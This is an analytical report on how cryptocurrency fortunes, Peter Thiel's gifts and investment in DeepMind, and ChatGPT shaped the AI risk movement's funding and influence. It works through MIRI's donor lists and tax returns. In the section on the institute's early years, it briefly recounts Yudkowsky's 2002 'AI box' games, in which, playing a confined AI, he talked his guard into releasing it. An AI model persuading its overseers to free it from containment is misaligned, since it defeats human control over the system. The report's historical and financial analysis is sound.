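# Cryptocurrency money, Peter Thiel and large language models in the funding and influence of the AI risk movement

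## The three claims and how to test them

The AI risk movement consists of the people and organisations that work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Its oldest organisation dates from 2000, and for years the movement depended on a handful of private donors. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, count $330 million given to the field by a single grantmaker by 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government.

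People tend to attribute the AI risk movement's rise in funding and influence to cryptocurrency fortunes, the investor Peter Thiel, or large language models. Weak versions of these explanations are trivially true (some crypto holders gave money), so only the strong versions need testing.

Cryptocurrency is digital money, and a steep rise in its price made some early holders very rich. The strong claim is that their fortunes paid for the movement's growth. *Transparency and Financials*, a page published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was founded in 2000, lends this some support. It lists MIRI's twelve largest contributors, each of whom has given at least $500,000. Five are crypto investors or developers: three anonymous holders of the currency Ethereum, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, and Jed McCaleb, who developed Ripple and Stellar. Sam Bankman-Fried's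 crypto exchange FTX also backed a large grantmaking fund in 2022 and went bankrupt the same year. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how the movement recruits and produces knowledge, partly credits that fund with bringing the movement's ideas into the mainstream.

Funding from Thiel, a venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal, came earlier, and the strong claim about him is that his money started the movement. Campos and Schiff call him the lead donor of MIRI, then known as the Singularity Institute. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced him to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became that company's first investor. On this account, he funded both the early warnings about superhuman AI and the first company that openly set out to build it. But Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names both Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype,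 as key funders in those years.

The strong version of the claim about large language models, which involves no donor, is that the AI risk movement had arguments and money but hardly any audience until ChatGPT brought it one. A large language model is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known product of this kind, in November 2022. Within months, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Campos and Schiff date the movement's shift "from niche to mainstream" to ChatGPT's release.

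All three claims could be partly true, because starting a movement, paying for its growth and finding it an audience are different things. The claims conflict over 2022 and 2023. *Field building* credits the movement's breakthrough partly to FTX's money, while Campos and Schiff credit it mostly to a product that anyone could try.

### The movement and its neighbours

Research institutes such as MIRI and the Alignment Research Center study how to keep very capable AI systems in line with human intentions. Grantmakers fund them, chiefly Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Training programmes and student clubs bring in newcomers. SERI MATS, for instance, pairs candidates with experienced researchers for six months. Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute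 (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety address governments and the public, often through open letters.

AI companies that run their own safety teams are the hardest to classify. Dario Amodei led safety work at OpenAI before leaving to found a competitor, Anthropic. Campos and Schiff find that some members of the movement think such firms are far more careful than their rivals, while others hold them chiefly responsible for speeding up the danger.

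Much of the AI risk movement's money and many of its recruits come from effective altruism, which uses evidence and reasoning to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Effective altruists also fund global health and farm-animal welfare, so not all of their giving goes to the AI risk movement. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, is one reason to care about extinction, but a person who expects dangerous AI within ten years can also worry for the sake of people already alive. Much early concern about AI extinction came from the rationalist community, the network around the website LessWrong. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose warnings made headlines in 2023, came from academic computer science.

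Writers disagree about how broadly to define the AI risk movement. *Field building* treats the overlapping groups as one "epistemic community", people with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres define the movement much more broadly. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), they trace it to a group of ideologies ranging from transhumanism to longtermism, and they connect that group with eugenics. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, finds the landscape "more fragmented and less sinister" than the critics do, as he told Eva Roytburg in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025).

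The research field of AI safety differs from the AI risk movement. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines a simple account on which the field includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. That would cover work on biased hiring software, which the AI risk movement mostly leaves to AI ethics researchers. Safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) reports that 83.1% of co-authorship ties stayed within one of the two groups, based on 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. A donor to "AI safety" in the narrow sense has therefore usually funded only one group, and anyone adding up the money has to decide whether to include funding for the other.

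### Gifts, shares and political spending

Gifts to nonprofits pay for people and their time. According to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), Open Philanthropy gave more than $1.5 million to launch a Stanford University initiative that supports student research, holds an annual conference and sponsors a student group. Open Philanthropy also helped support dozens of student clubs elsewhere. The Inquirer reports that for about a decade, most such money went into persuading elite institutions. More recently, some groups have started paying to reach a mass audience. ControlAI, a campaign group, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views.

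A US charity owns the money it receives. Donors may restrict a grant to one project or pay it in instalments, but they cannot ordinarily ask for it back. Their lasting power comes from deciding whether to give again. A charity with one big funder soon learns what that funder likes, and a funder who picks applicants with similar views doesn't need to persuade them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes a body to watch for AI systems slipping out of human control, warns that analysts and institutional priorities "tend to follow funding" and recommends that the body take no money from the companies it monitors.

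Money invested in an AI company pays mainly for computers and engineers, most of whom work on making the systems more capable. Investors keep much more than donors do. They get a claim on the company's future value, the right to sell their shares subject to the company's rules, and sometimes votes or a board seat, though a small stake may carry no say at all. If the company prospers, they can also give their profits to nonprofits, perhaps a decade after investing. The same people often both invest and donate. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind while supporting nonprofits that worried about the technology, and Fortune (2020) reported that his donation to an AI company, Faculty, helped it hire safety specialists.

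Political spending pays for advertisements, campaign workers and lobbyists. US law limits how much one person may give to a federal candidate, but not how much they may give to a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates. The spender chooses the race and the message but cannot control how the winner votes, though a legislator who has seen a well-financed campaign defeat a colleague may avoid opposing the spender. Ordinary charities may not back candidates, so a donor who wants to fund both research and election campaigns needs separate organizations.

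Adding these channels together produces figures that are hard to use. A report by the Bull Moose Project, which is critical of the movement, combined gifts to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations into one total of more than $611 million. That total does not show how much went on elections and how much on research salaries. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post passage relaying the report and calls the passage deceptive.

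### Size, timing and what would have happened anyway

Any claim that money had an effect has to pass three tests: what share of the total the money made up, whether it came at the right time, and what would probably have happened without it.

The size test divides a donor's money by the field's total funding, but estimates of that total differ widely. Campos and Schiff's $330 million covers one funder's grants to the field up to 2023. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic who maps the movement's finances, worked from public data that gave totals of $500 million and $883 million. In a post preserved in *Test Information Space*, an online collection of saved links, she noted that both totals left out $665 million belonging to FLI, and she raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The omitted money made up more than half of the smaller revised total. The Bull Moose Project puts the spending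 of a network around Coefficient Giving at $5.9 billion, but Coefficient Giving supports a wide range of causes, so this figure can't be used as a total for AI. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres arrive at tens of billions. They count what Elon Musk, Thiel, Marc Andreessen and others have put into a bundle of ideologies that, in their view, also drives the effort to build superhuman AI.

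Musk's $10 million gift to FLI in 2015 is 3% of Campos and Schiff's figure and less than 0.2% of the Bull Moose Project's. Neither percentage is much help in judging the gift's influence, because FLI was new in 2015 and the field around it was small. It is better to compare a gift with the money that the same organisation, or the same line of work, had available in the same years.

Timing can quickly rule out a claim. The money has to arrive early enough before the effect for the recipient to hire people and for those people to produce something, so a grant in November rarely explains headlines in December. The same test applies to technology. Timelines Wiki dates the "mainstreaming" of AI safety to 2013 through 2022, which ends about when ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT cannot have caused that part of the growth. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, so the claim that Thiel started the movement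 depends heavily on the date of his first gift.

The last test is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Campos and Schiff apply it to the case that the movement argues about most, Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, or a little sooner, while the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say in how OpenAI approached safety. The size test gives the defenders some support, since the grant was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founding backers had announced. But the $1 billion was a commitment, and the less of it the backers paid, the larger the grant's share of OpenAI's actual funding. The defenders' two arguments also pull against each other, because the easier the grant was to replace, the less reason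 OpenAI had to listen to Open Philanthropy.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant. Researchers can still check whether other donors were ready to give, whether the recipient had reserves, and how similar projects did without such a gift. The answers seldom settle a dispute, but they can rule out the more exaggerated claims on either side.

The tests are needed because money and attention can rise together without either causing the other. Suppose a small charity has warned for years that the old dam above a town could fail, and in March a crack appears. That year, newspaper articles about the dam rise from 10 to 150 and gifts to the charity rise from $200,000 to $3 million, both fifteenfold increases. A critic concludes that donors bought the coverage, while the charity's fundraiser thinks the articles led people to give. Both could be wrong, because the crack alone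 was enough to alarm editors and donors. Dates would help test the critic's claim, since gifts that came in September could not have bought articles that ran in April. It would also help to compare the dam with another cracked dam that no charity had campaigned about. Even then, older gifts may have affected the coverage, because reporters in April needed an engineer to quote and the charity already employed one.

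The release of ChatGPT may have set off the AI risk movement's rise in influence. Campos and Schiff report that public attention to AI jumped after the release and that Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants for AI policy. They also think a decade of earlier funding had put the movement's people in a position to be heard when attention rose. If they are right, the movement's influence depended on both money and technology, and dividing the credit into percentages would not mean much.

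In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors, Eva Roytburg reports. He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China saw more benefit than harm in AI, against 39% in the United States. Those figures don't show that the donors caused the distrust, because they compare two countries at one moment, and China and the United States differ in many ways besides the reach of AI risk charities. Polls of Americans from before and after the large gifts would be better evidence. Adelstein objected that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. If so, the donors' supposed propaganda has done little to shape most people's worries, but Roytburg's article cites no survey to support his claim either. He also argued, correctly,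 that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious is no argument against the risk, and the same is true if their money helped spread the idea.

### What the records show and leave out

Most US nonprofits must file a yearly public tax return, Form 990, which lists their income, spending, senior staff pay and larger grants. A public charity reports its large contributors to the tax authority but may remove their names from the public copy, whereas a private foundation has to publish both its grants and its contributors. A gift is therefore often easier to trace through the giver's filings. The Thiel Foundation is a private foundation, so its grants are on the public record in a way that an individual's cheque would not be. Records also appear late, and MIRI, for example, plans to publish its 2025 accounts in late 2026.

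Some organisations voluntarily publish donor lists. MIRI's is more open than most, but it gives no amounts. A contributor of $500,000 may appear next to one who gave many times as much, so the list cannot show whether the five crypto contributors supplied a tenth of MIRI's money or most of it. It also does not name three of the five. Another entry, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, is a nonprofit that raises money from others, and the list does not identify its donors. Grant databases such as Coefficient Giving's are better, since they usually state the recipient, purpose, date and sum, but the grantmaker decides what to enter.

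Donor-advised funds also make donors harder to trace. A donor pays into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends where the money should go. The charity makes the grant in its own name, and the recipient's records may name only the charity. Super PACs, by contrast, must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, with dates and amounts. But if a donor is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its own donors, the super PAC's filing won't show who they are, and the money is called dark money.

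Shareholdings in private companies are the least visible of all. No public register lists the owners of a private US company, so outsiders mostly learn about stakes from press reports, court cases or the documents a company publishes when it goes public.

Pledges cause the opposite problem, because people count them before anyone has paid. The Bull Moose Project includes $37.8 billion in public pledges in its account of the movement's wealth. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile article, predicts that shares in OpenAI and Anthropic will provide well over $100 billion for philanthropy if the companies go public above their latest valuations. Until then, the owners have few chances to sell. The price may fall before they do, and some may spend the money on causes unrelated to AI.

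## Thiel's gifts to the Singularity Institute and his stake in DeepMind, 2000 to 2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 20-year-old writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Atkins). The founders wanted to hasten the singularity, a supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and technology starts to change faster than people can follow. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose on the institute's tax returns until 2006 was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 the institute began work on Flare, a programming language for writing such a system, and gave it up two years later.

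The Atkinses provided the institute's first money. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's analysis of the institute's tax returns, shows that from 2002 to 2004 the institute filed the short return that small nonprofits use, and paid Yudkowsky through research grants instead of a salary. According to the returns, no public funds went into these grants because he was an officer, so insiders probably paid for them.

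Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that a superhuman machine would not necessarily follow human morality, however intelligent it was. Anyone who built one would therefore first have to work out how to give it goals that people could live with, and how to keep those goals intact while it rewrote its own code. His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was an early attempt at such a design. In 2002 he twice played an AI locked in a box, and both times he persuaded the person guarding it to let it out.

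The institute still wanted to build a safe AI before somebody else built a dangerous one, and its 2013 mission statement allowed for creating a superhuman system "as necessary". But the institute was already worried about extinction by the time Thiel appeared.

### What Thiel gave, and when

Thiel's first recorded support came more than five years after the institute's founding. From December 20, 2005 to February 19, 2006, he led a fundraising drive that matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and the drive reached its target. He joined the institute's board of advisors six days before the drive ended. The institute had moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area a year earlier. *SIAI* found that it began 2006 with about $95,000. The previous year's return implies $165,000, apparently because it left out some spending. On the lower figure, Thiel's match slightly exceeded the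 value of everything the institute owned.

Thiel gave the Singularity Institute $125,000 in 2007. The next dated amount comes from a February 2011 interview, in which the institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that they had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel (Karnofsky 2011).

These three amounts add up to $475,000, so if the usual total of about $1.6 million is right, most of his support must have come at other times. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000. This supports the usual figure, but the entry names the foundation, so it may leave out cheques that Thiel wrote himself. It may also include other people's money, because MIRI counts "matching funds leveraged" in the totals of its recent donors and may have done the same for Thiel.

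The same list shows $1,631,447 from Jaan Tallinn, $4,447 more than from the Thiel Foundation. So Campos and Schiff's description of Thiel as the institute's lead donor fits only the early years.

It is easier to put bounds on Thiel's share of the institute's income than to calculate it exactly. The table combines his known gifts with figures from the institute's tax returns. The donation totals for 2010 to 2014 come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

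| Period | Money the institute raised | From Thiel | His share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching drive, winter 2005–06 | about $200,000 | up to $100,000 | up to half |
| 2007 | at least $323,000 in donations | $125,000 | at most 39% |
| Year to February 2011 | $500,000 to $700,000 (spoken estimate) | $250,000 | 36% to 50% |
| 2010 to 2014 | $4,993,000 in donations | at most $1,627,000 | at most 33% |

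The estimate for the year to February 2011 is probably too high. After the interview, the institute's chief operating officer wrote to Karnofsky that receipts were $631,794 in 2009 and would be higher for 2010. The tax return for 2010 shows income of $914,898, and $250,000 is 27% of that. Thiel's share was surely below the 33% in the last row, which assumes that the foundation's whole recorded total arrived in those five years.

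Another donor, Robert Zahra, nearly matched Thiel in 2007 with $123,000, and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000.

### The years when the institute needed him

The institute had survived for five years without Thiel and could presumably have carried on as a group of enthusiasts with one researcher. But it could hardly have kept several paid staff and a yearly conference from 2006 to 2009 without him. His 2007 gift was larger than the reported cost of that year's conference, $101,577. Losing his money in 2007 would also have hurt the institute in 2008, because it saved part of its 2007 income and spent it that year, when it ran the only deficit that *SIAI* found between 2002 and 2009.

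A former contractor stole $118,803 from the institute, and an intern discovered the theft in November 2009. Going by the ProPublica figures, the institute entered 2010 with about $170,000, enough for some three months of that year's spending. It could not have lost a donor of Thiel's size without cutting jobs. This conclusion depends more on the institute's small reserve than on Thiel's exact share of its funding in 2008 and 2009.

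In 2010 the institute depended less on Thiel than before. It spent $644,669 that year, and without his $250,000 it would still have covered its costs by about $20,000. Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched $125,000 of donations that winter. Donations passed $1 million in 2012 and reached $1.3 million in 2013, when the institute spent $702,000. Its first large gifts from cryptocurrency holders came later.

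Thiel's money mostly paid for people. In early 2011 the institute's four full-time employees earned about $226,000 between them, including $80,000 for Yudkowsky, so Thiel's $250,000 would have paid all four. Visiting fellows got room and board, and a few also received $1,500 a month.

Thiel seems to have had little formal power in return for his gifts, since advisory boards ordinarily have no vote. By contrast, Evans, whom MIRI credits with $639,196, was chairman of the governing board by 2014, and a commenter on *SIAI* reported in 2011 that three major recent donors sat on that board. Thiel's influence came from the institute's need for further donations from him, and that need was shrinking.

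The institute was also a minor interest for Thiel. ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation* shows charitable payments of $35.8 million from 2011 to 2014. The institute would have received less than 5% of that even if all the foundation's support for it had come in those four years. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, left in 2012 to co-found MetaMed, which sold personalised medical research to wealthy clients. Thiel put $500,000 into the company, nearly a third of what his foundation gave the institute in total.

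### The Singularity Summits

Thiel also helped start the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had popularized the idea of the singularity. The first Summit took place at Stanford University on May 13, 2006. The institute held another in each of the next six years, in San Francisco, San Jose or New York.

The organisers wanted a large audience, so Tyler Emerson, the institute's director, advertised the second Summit at $50 a ticket and wrote that such an event would normally cost hundreds. *SIAI* dates the first entrance fees to 2008, but Emerson was already selling tickets in August 2007 (*The Singularity Summit 2007*, Emerson 2007). Newspapers and magazines covered the talks, and many more people watched the recordings than came in person.

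The Summit first made a surplus in 2010. The institute's programmes brought in $282,134 in 2011, presumably most of it from the Summit. This was more than Thiel's $250,000, but the institute had to pay for the event out of that income. Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Summit in December 2012. The institute took the name MIRI the next month and turned from publicity to mathematical research.

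It is unclear how much of this depended on Thiel. His name and money helped the institute hold the first Summits when it could not have risked $100,000 on a conference by itself. By 2010, ticket buyers and sponsors were paying for the event.

### How DeepMind's founders reached Thiel

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build machines with general intelligence and went to America to seek funding. The fullest account of what followed is Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026). It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, so it partly reflects his memory of events.

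According to *Book Review*, an essay on Mallaby's book in the newsletter Millicosm, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis had prepared for a party at Thiel's house by thinking about chess, which Thiel also played. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), citing The New York Times, reports that he told Thiel the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, though the two pieces have the same value.

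Thiel invested in DeepMind through Founders Fund, the venture capital firm he co-founded in 2005. According to one secondary account, the firm initially invested about $2.5 million. If that figure is roughly right, it was more than Thiel's foundation ever gave the Singularity Institute.

Thiel had doubts about DeepMind's location in Britain. *Book Review*, another essay on Mallaby's book, in the newsletter AI Book Review, reports his remark that investing in AI in Britain was like investing in Cambodia. According to *Book review*, a discussion of the book on LessWrong, Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because so few investors would touch it, but by late 2012 he would not put in more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre complaint for 2012.

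Tallinn invested in DeepMind later than people often assume. A commenter who is evidently Tallinn wrote under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he did not take part in the first round, and that his fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Press reports at the time put the price between $400 million and $650 million, which would make Tallinn's 1% worth $4 million to $6.5 million, well over twice his recorded gifts to MIRI. Founders Fund's return depends on how much of DeepMind it still owned. Every 10% it owned would have brought in $40 million to $65 million, at least sixteen times the reported $2.5 million. The investment was therefore very probably highly profitable, even if later funding rounds had reduced the firm's stake.

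### Whether Thiel's money started the movement

Thiel's first recorded support came too late for him to have started this work, which was already five years old. By then, Yudkowsky had published his main early proposals for making AI safe, and the institute had hired a director and moved to Silicon Valley.

People also worked on these questions at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with backing from a school endowed by the technology author James Martin. Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), for which Yudkowsky wrote chapters in 2005. The two groups shared ideas and readers, but Oxford gave Bostrom a university's standing, which the Singularity Institute lacked. His *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger public.

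Much of the institute's early readership came from blogs. The economist Robin Hanson launched Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote there before he set up LessWrong in February 2009. By April he had finished the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to reason well that also covered AI. Many of the institute's visiting fellows discovered it through LessWrong. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* cites surveys in which at least four major donors of 2013 had first encountered the institute's ideas through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which he began in 2010.

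Yudkowsky did this writing on a salary he had drawn from the institute since 2006, and Thiel was among the donors who funded that salary. People sometimes describe the writing as unpaid, but that is fair only for Hanson's other contributors and LessWrong's volunteers. Thiel's contribution to the salary is the best argument for his importance. If his money freed Yudkowsky to write every day for two or three years, it helped to create the audience from which later donors and researchers came. Yudkowsky would probably have written some of the Sequences anyway, but more slowly, since he had written a great deal on much less money before 2006.

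Thiel's endorsement helped the institute less than one might expect. When Karnofsky asked in 2011 why so few impressive people backed the institute, the staff named Thiel and Tallinn as the two biggest names among its supporters. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel and remained unconvinced. He wanted to talk to Tallinn, who had reportedly spent several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas and found none. Karnofsky and Tallinn corresponded that summer, and Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, joined their first call. Karnofsky later helped found Open Philanthropy, which has given MIRI $15.9 million, almost ten times the Thiel Foundation's total.

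The staff also told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding, though they could imagine a project to build safe AI that would cost several million dollars a year. By then a shortage of money no longer held the institute back. Karnofsky thought the institute lacked evidence of competence, such as patents, notable publications or working products.

Thiel's gifts kept a small group going and let it grow during about four years when few others would fund it. Without him, the movement would probably still have existed in 2010, with Bostrom's institute at its centre and a smaller, poorer organisation around Yudkowsky.

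### The case that he did more to speed up AI

Some people think Thiel's larger effect was on the technology itself. They argue that DeepMind needed money when hardly any investor took general AI seriously, that Thiel supplied it, and that DeepMind's success then drew Google and its rivals into a contest. The Millicosm review calls DeepMind's founders "the team that would inaugurate the AI race". If they are right, speeding up such an important technology by even a few months could matter more than anything the institute did with the $1.6 million.

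The weak point in this argument is that Hassabis and Legg might have found another first backer a few months later. They were unusually persuasive founders, and other investors, including Tallinn, joined within two rounds. Google was also interested in general AI before it bought DeepMind. It was hosting a conference on the subject in 2011, and the institute's staff told Karnofsky that a friend of theirs had joined a Google team working on it. Most of the money for DeepMind's later work came from Google, not Thiel.

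Thiel may have helped DeepMind start, and his later refusal to invest more may also have contributed to its sale to a buyer with far more computers. The LessWrong review attributes the sale to DeepMind's growing difficulty in raising money and to Hassabis's dislike of spending his time on fundraising. Thiel's withdrawal in late 2012 can only have made raising money harder.

Thiel's investment in DeepMind probably had a larger effect on AI than his gifts to the Singularity Institute had on AI safety in the same years. This judgement rests on what DeepMind became, and the size of the effect depends on how long the founders would have searched for funding without him. He was one of the more consequential investors of the period if the company would otherwise have failed, but a minor figure in the history of AI if it would only have been delayed by three months.

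The gifts and the investment are also hard to separate. When Thiel first supported the institute in 2005, its stated purpose was still to build an AI, whatever he later said he thought he was funding. In 2008 it helped to launch OpenCog, a project to build general AI led by Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research. Thiel also came to DeepMind through the institute's conference and its founder, so if his investment did hasten dangerous AI, the people warning about the danger had introduced him to the company.

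## Cryptocurrency holders become major donors, 2013 to 2021

MIRI no longer depended on Thiel when the first crypto fortunes appeared. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, dates from January 2009. Ethereum, a network that runs programs as well as handling payments, opened in 2015 with its own currency, ether. People who bought bitcoin or ether early and kept it could become very rich without founding a company or inheriting money. Some of them gave to organisations concerned with AI risk. One gift in 2021 was worth, on paper, about twice the $330 million that Open Philanthropy had given the whole field by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff.

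### Why crypto money reached this cause

Bitcoin's first enthusiasts and Yudkowsky's readers overlapped before either group had much money. Both groups drew on 1990s mailing lists where programmers discussed cryptography, digital cash and the far future. Wei Dai, whose 1998 proposal for digital money the original bitcoin paper cites, wrote often on LessWrong. Hal Finney, who received the first bitcoin payment, wrote for both Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. So when cryptocurrency prices rose, some of the newly rich had known the argument about dangerous AI for years, and the charities did not have to seek out or persuade them. Most crypto holders presumably had no interest in the subject, but the field was so small that it needed only a few donors.

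The fortunes also came suddenly and looked as if they might vanish. One ether was worth about $1,240 in January 2018, based on the value of a gift Jaan Tallinn made that month. Its price fell by around nine-tenths within the year, then rose to about $3,600 by May 2021. These swings gave holders a good reason to donate during a boom.

US tax law favors donating tokens over selling them and donating the cash. Suppose a US donor paid $10,000 for tokens that are now worth $1 million. If she sells them, she owes tax on a gain of $990,000. At the top federal rate on long-held investments, 23.8%, she pays $235,620 and has $764,380 left to give. If she gives the tokens to a public charity instead, nobody pays tax on the gain, and the charity can sell them and keep the full $1 million, which is 31% more. She also saves more on her income tax. At the top rate of 37%, deducting $1 million saves her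 $370,000, compared with $282,821 for deducting $764,380. She can deduct such gifts only up to 30% of her income in one year, but she can carry the rest forward for five years.

The tax rule explains why donors gave tokens, and perhaps why they gave so much, but not why they chose AI risk. Anyone whose shares have risen in value, including the founders of Facebook, can save tax in the same way by donating them to other causes, such as an opera house.

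### Tallinn, McCaleb and Buterin

Tallinn was already a rich man and a donor when he moved into crypto, which probably multiplied what he could give. He had sold his shares in Skype in 2005 and was supporting MIRI by the winter of 2010. Kahn (2020) reports in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn later kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. A business publication had estimated that wealth at $900 million in 2019, so he may have held $450 million or more in crypto.

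According to Kahn, Tallinn gave the British AI company Faculty 350 ether in January 2018, then worth about $434,000, and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, worth about $316,000. Tallinn told Kahn that selling the coins first would have brought an unnecessary tax bill and reduced the gift. Faculty's accountants had to find somebody who knew how to record cryptocurrency. They entered it as an intangible asset, so a fall in its price would lower the value on the company's books, but a rise would not appear. Faculty sold about $144,000 of the ether in the year to March 2020 and kept most of the rest. Every recipient of tokens has to choose whether to sell at once and know its budget or hold them and let next year's salaries depend on the market.

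Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he largely finances. Several advisers assess each application separately, and software combines their assessments into a proposed division of the money, which Tallinn can adjust. In 2020 he tied his giving to the price of ether, promising that his grants in each year from 2021 to 2024 would total at least 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year. The minimum for 2023 was $23.8 million, and by his own count he gave $44 million.

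Jed McCaleb created Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange. He had earlier written eDonkey, a file-sharing program that competed with Kazaa, which Tallinn helped write. MIRI credits McCaleb with $773,137 in donations, less than half of what it credits to the Thiel Foundation.

Vitalik Buterin, the largest crypto donor, left university in 2014 with a $100,000 fellowship from Thiel's foundation. MIRI credits Buterin with $5.4 million in donations. He gave about $4 million of that in ether in May 2021, the same month as his much larger gift to FLI.

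### About half of MIRI's large gifts

MIRI has two donor lists, one with totals and one without. The named donors on the list without totals are ordered from largest to smallest, according to the totals on the other list. If the three anonymous Ethereum investors on that list are ordered the same way, each gave an amount between the totals of the nearest named donors above and below.

| Donor | Total given to MIRI |
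|---|---|
| Anonymous Ethereum investor, 2018 and 2021 | at least $15.9 million |
| Open Philanthropy | $15.9 million |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5.4 million |
| Anonymous Ethereum investor, 2026 | $1.6 million to $5.4 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1.6 million |
| Thiel Foundation | $1.6 million |
| Anonymous Ethereum investor, 2017 | $1.1 million to $1.6 million |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1.1 million |
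| Jed McCaleb | $0.8 million |
| Three other donors combined | $2.0 million |

Using the lowest figures, the five crypto donors gave $24.8 million of $47.1 million, or 53%. Without the 2026 gift, which came long after the others, the share is 51%. The true share is probably higher, because the first donor's total is known only as a minimum.

The list of twelve leaves out three donors who gave more than $500,000, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $3.4 million. Adding them lowers the crypto share to 48%. Counting Tallinn and his fund as crypto donors then raises it to 58%, though some of Tallinn's own gifts came from Skype money. Some dollars may also be counted twice because of matching funds, so these lists only support an estimate of about half.

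At least $21.3 million of the $24.8 million came from two people, Buterin and the investor who gave in 2018 and 2021. Without them, crypto would have been a minor source of money for MIRI. The five crypto donors also made MIRI less dependent on Open Philanthropy, because one of them gave at least as much as it did. Open Philanthropy gave 72% of the money from the other seven donors, so if MIRI had relied on those seven alone, it would have had good reason to worry about that one funder's opinion of its research.

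These gifts came too late to have founded anything. MIRI was 17 years old when the first of the three anonymous investors gave.

### The Shiba Inu gift

Shiba Inu began in August 2020 as an imitation of Dogecoin, a currency based on an internet joke about a dog. Its pseudonymous founder, Ryoshi, sent half of all the tokens to Buterin. Malwa (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* that nobody had asked Buterin first, and that the promoters wanted to advertise that the inventor of Ethereum owned half the supply. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, found Ryoshi's own explanation in a mock technical paper, where Ryoshi wrote that the currency would survive as long as Buterin didn't sell.

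By the spring of 2021 Buterin's tokens had a quoted value of more than $1 billion. He expected the bubble to burst and wanted to get rid of them first. He needed two 78-digit numbers to access them. One was in his backpack. The other was in a closet in Canada, and his stepmother read it to him over the phone. He sold what he could for ether and gave $50 million to GiveWell. He divided the remaining tokens equally between CryptoRelief, a fund for India's Covid emergency, and FLI.

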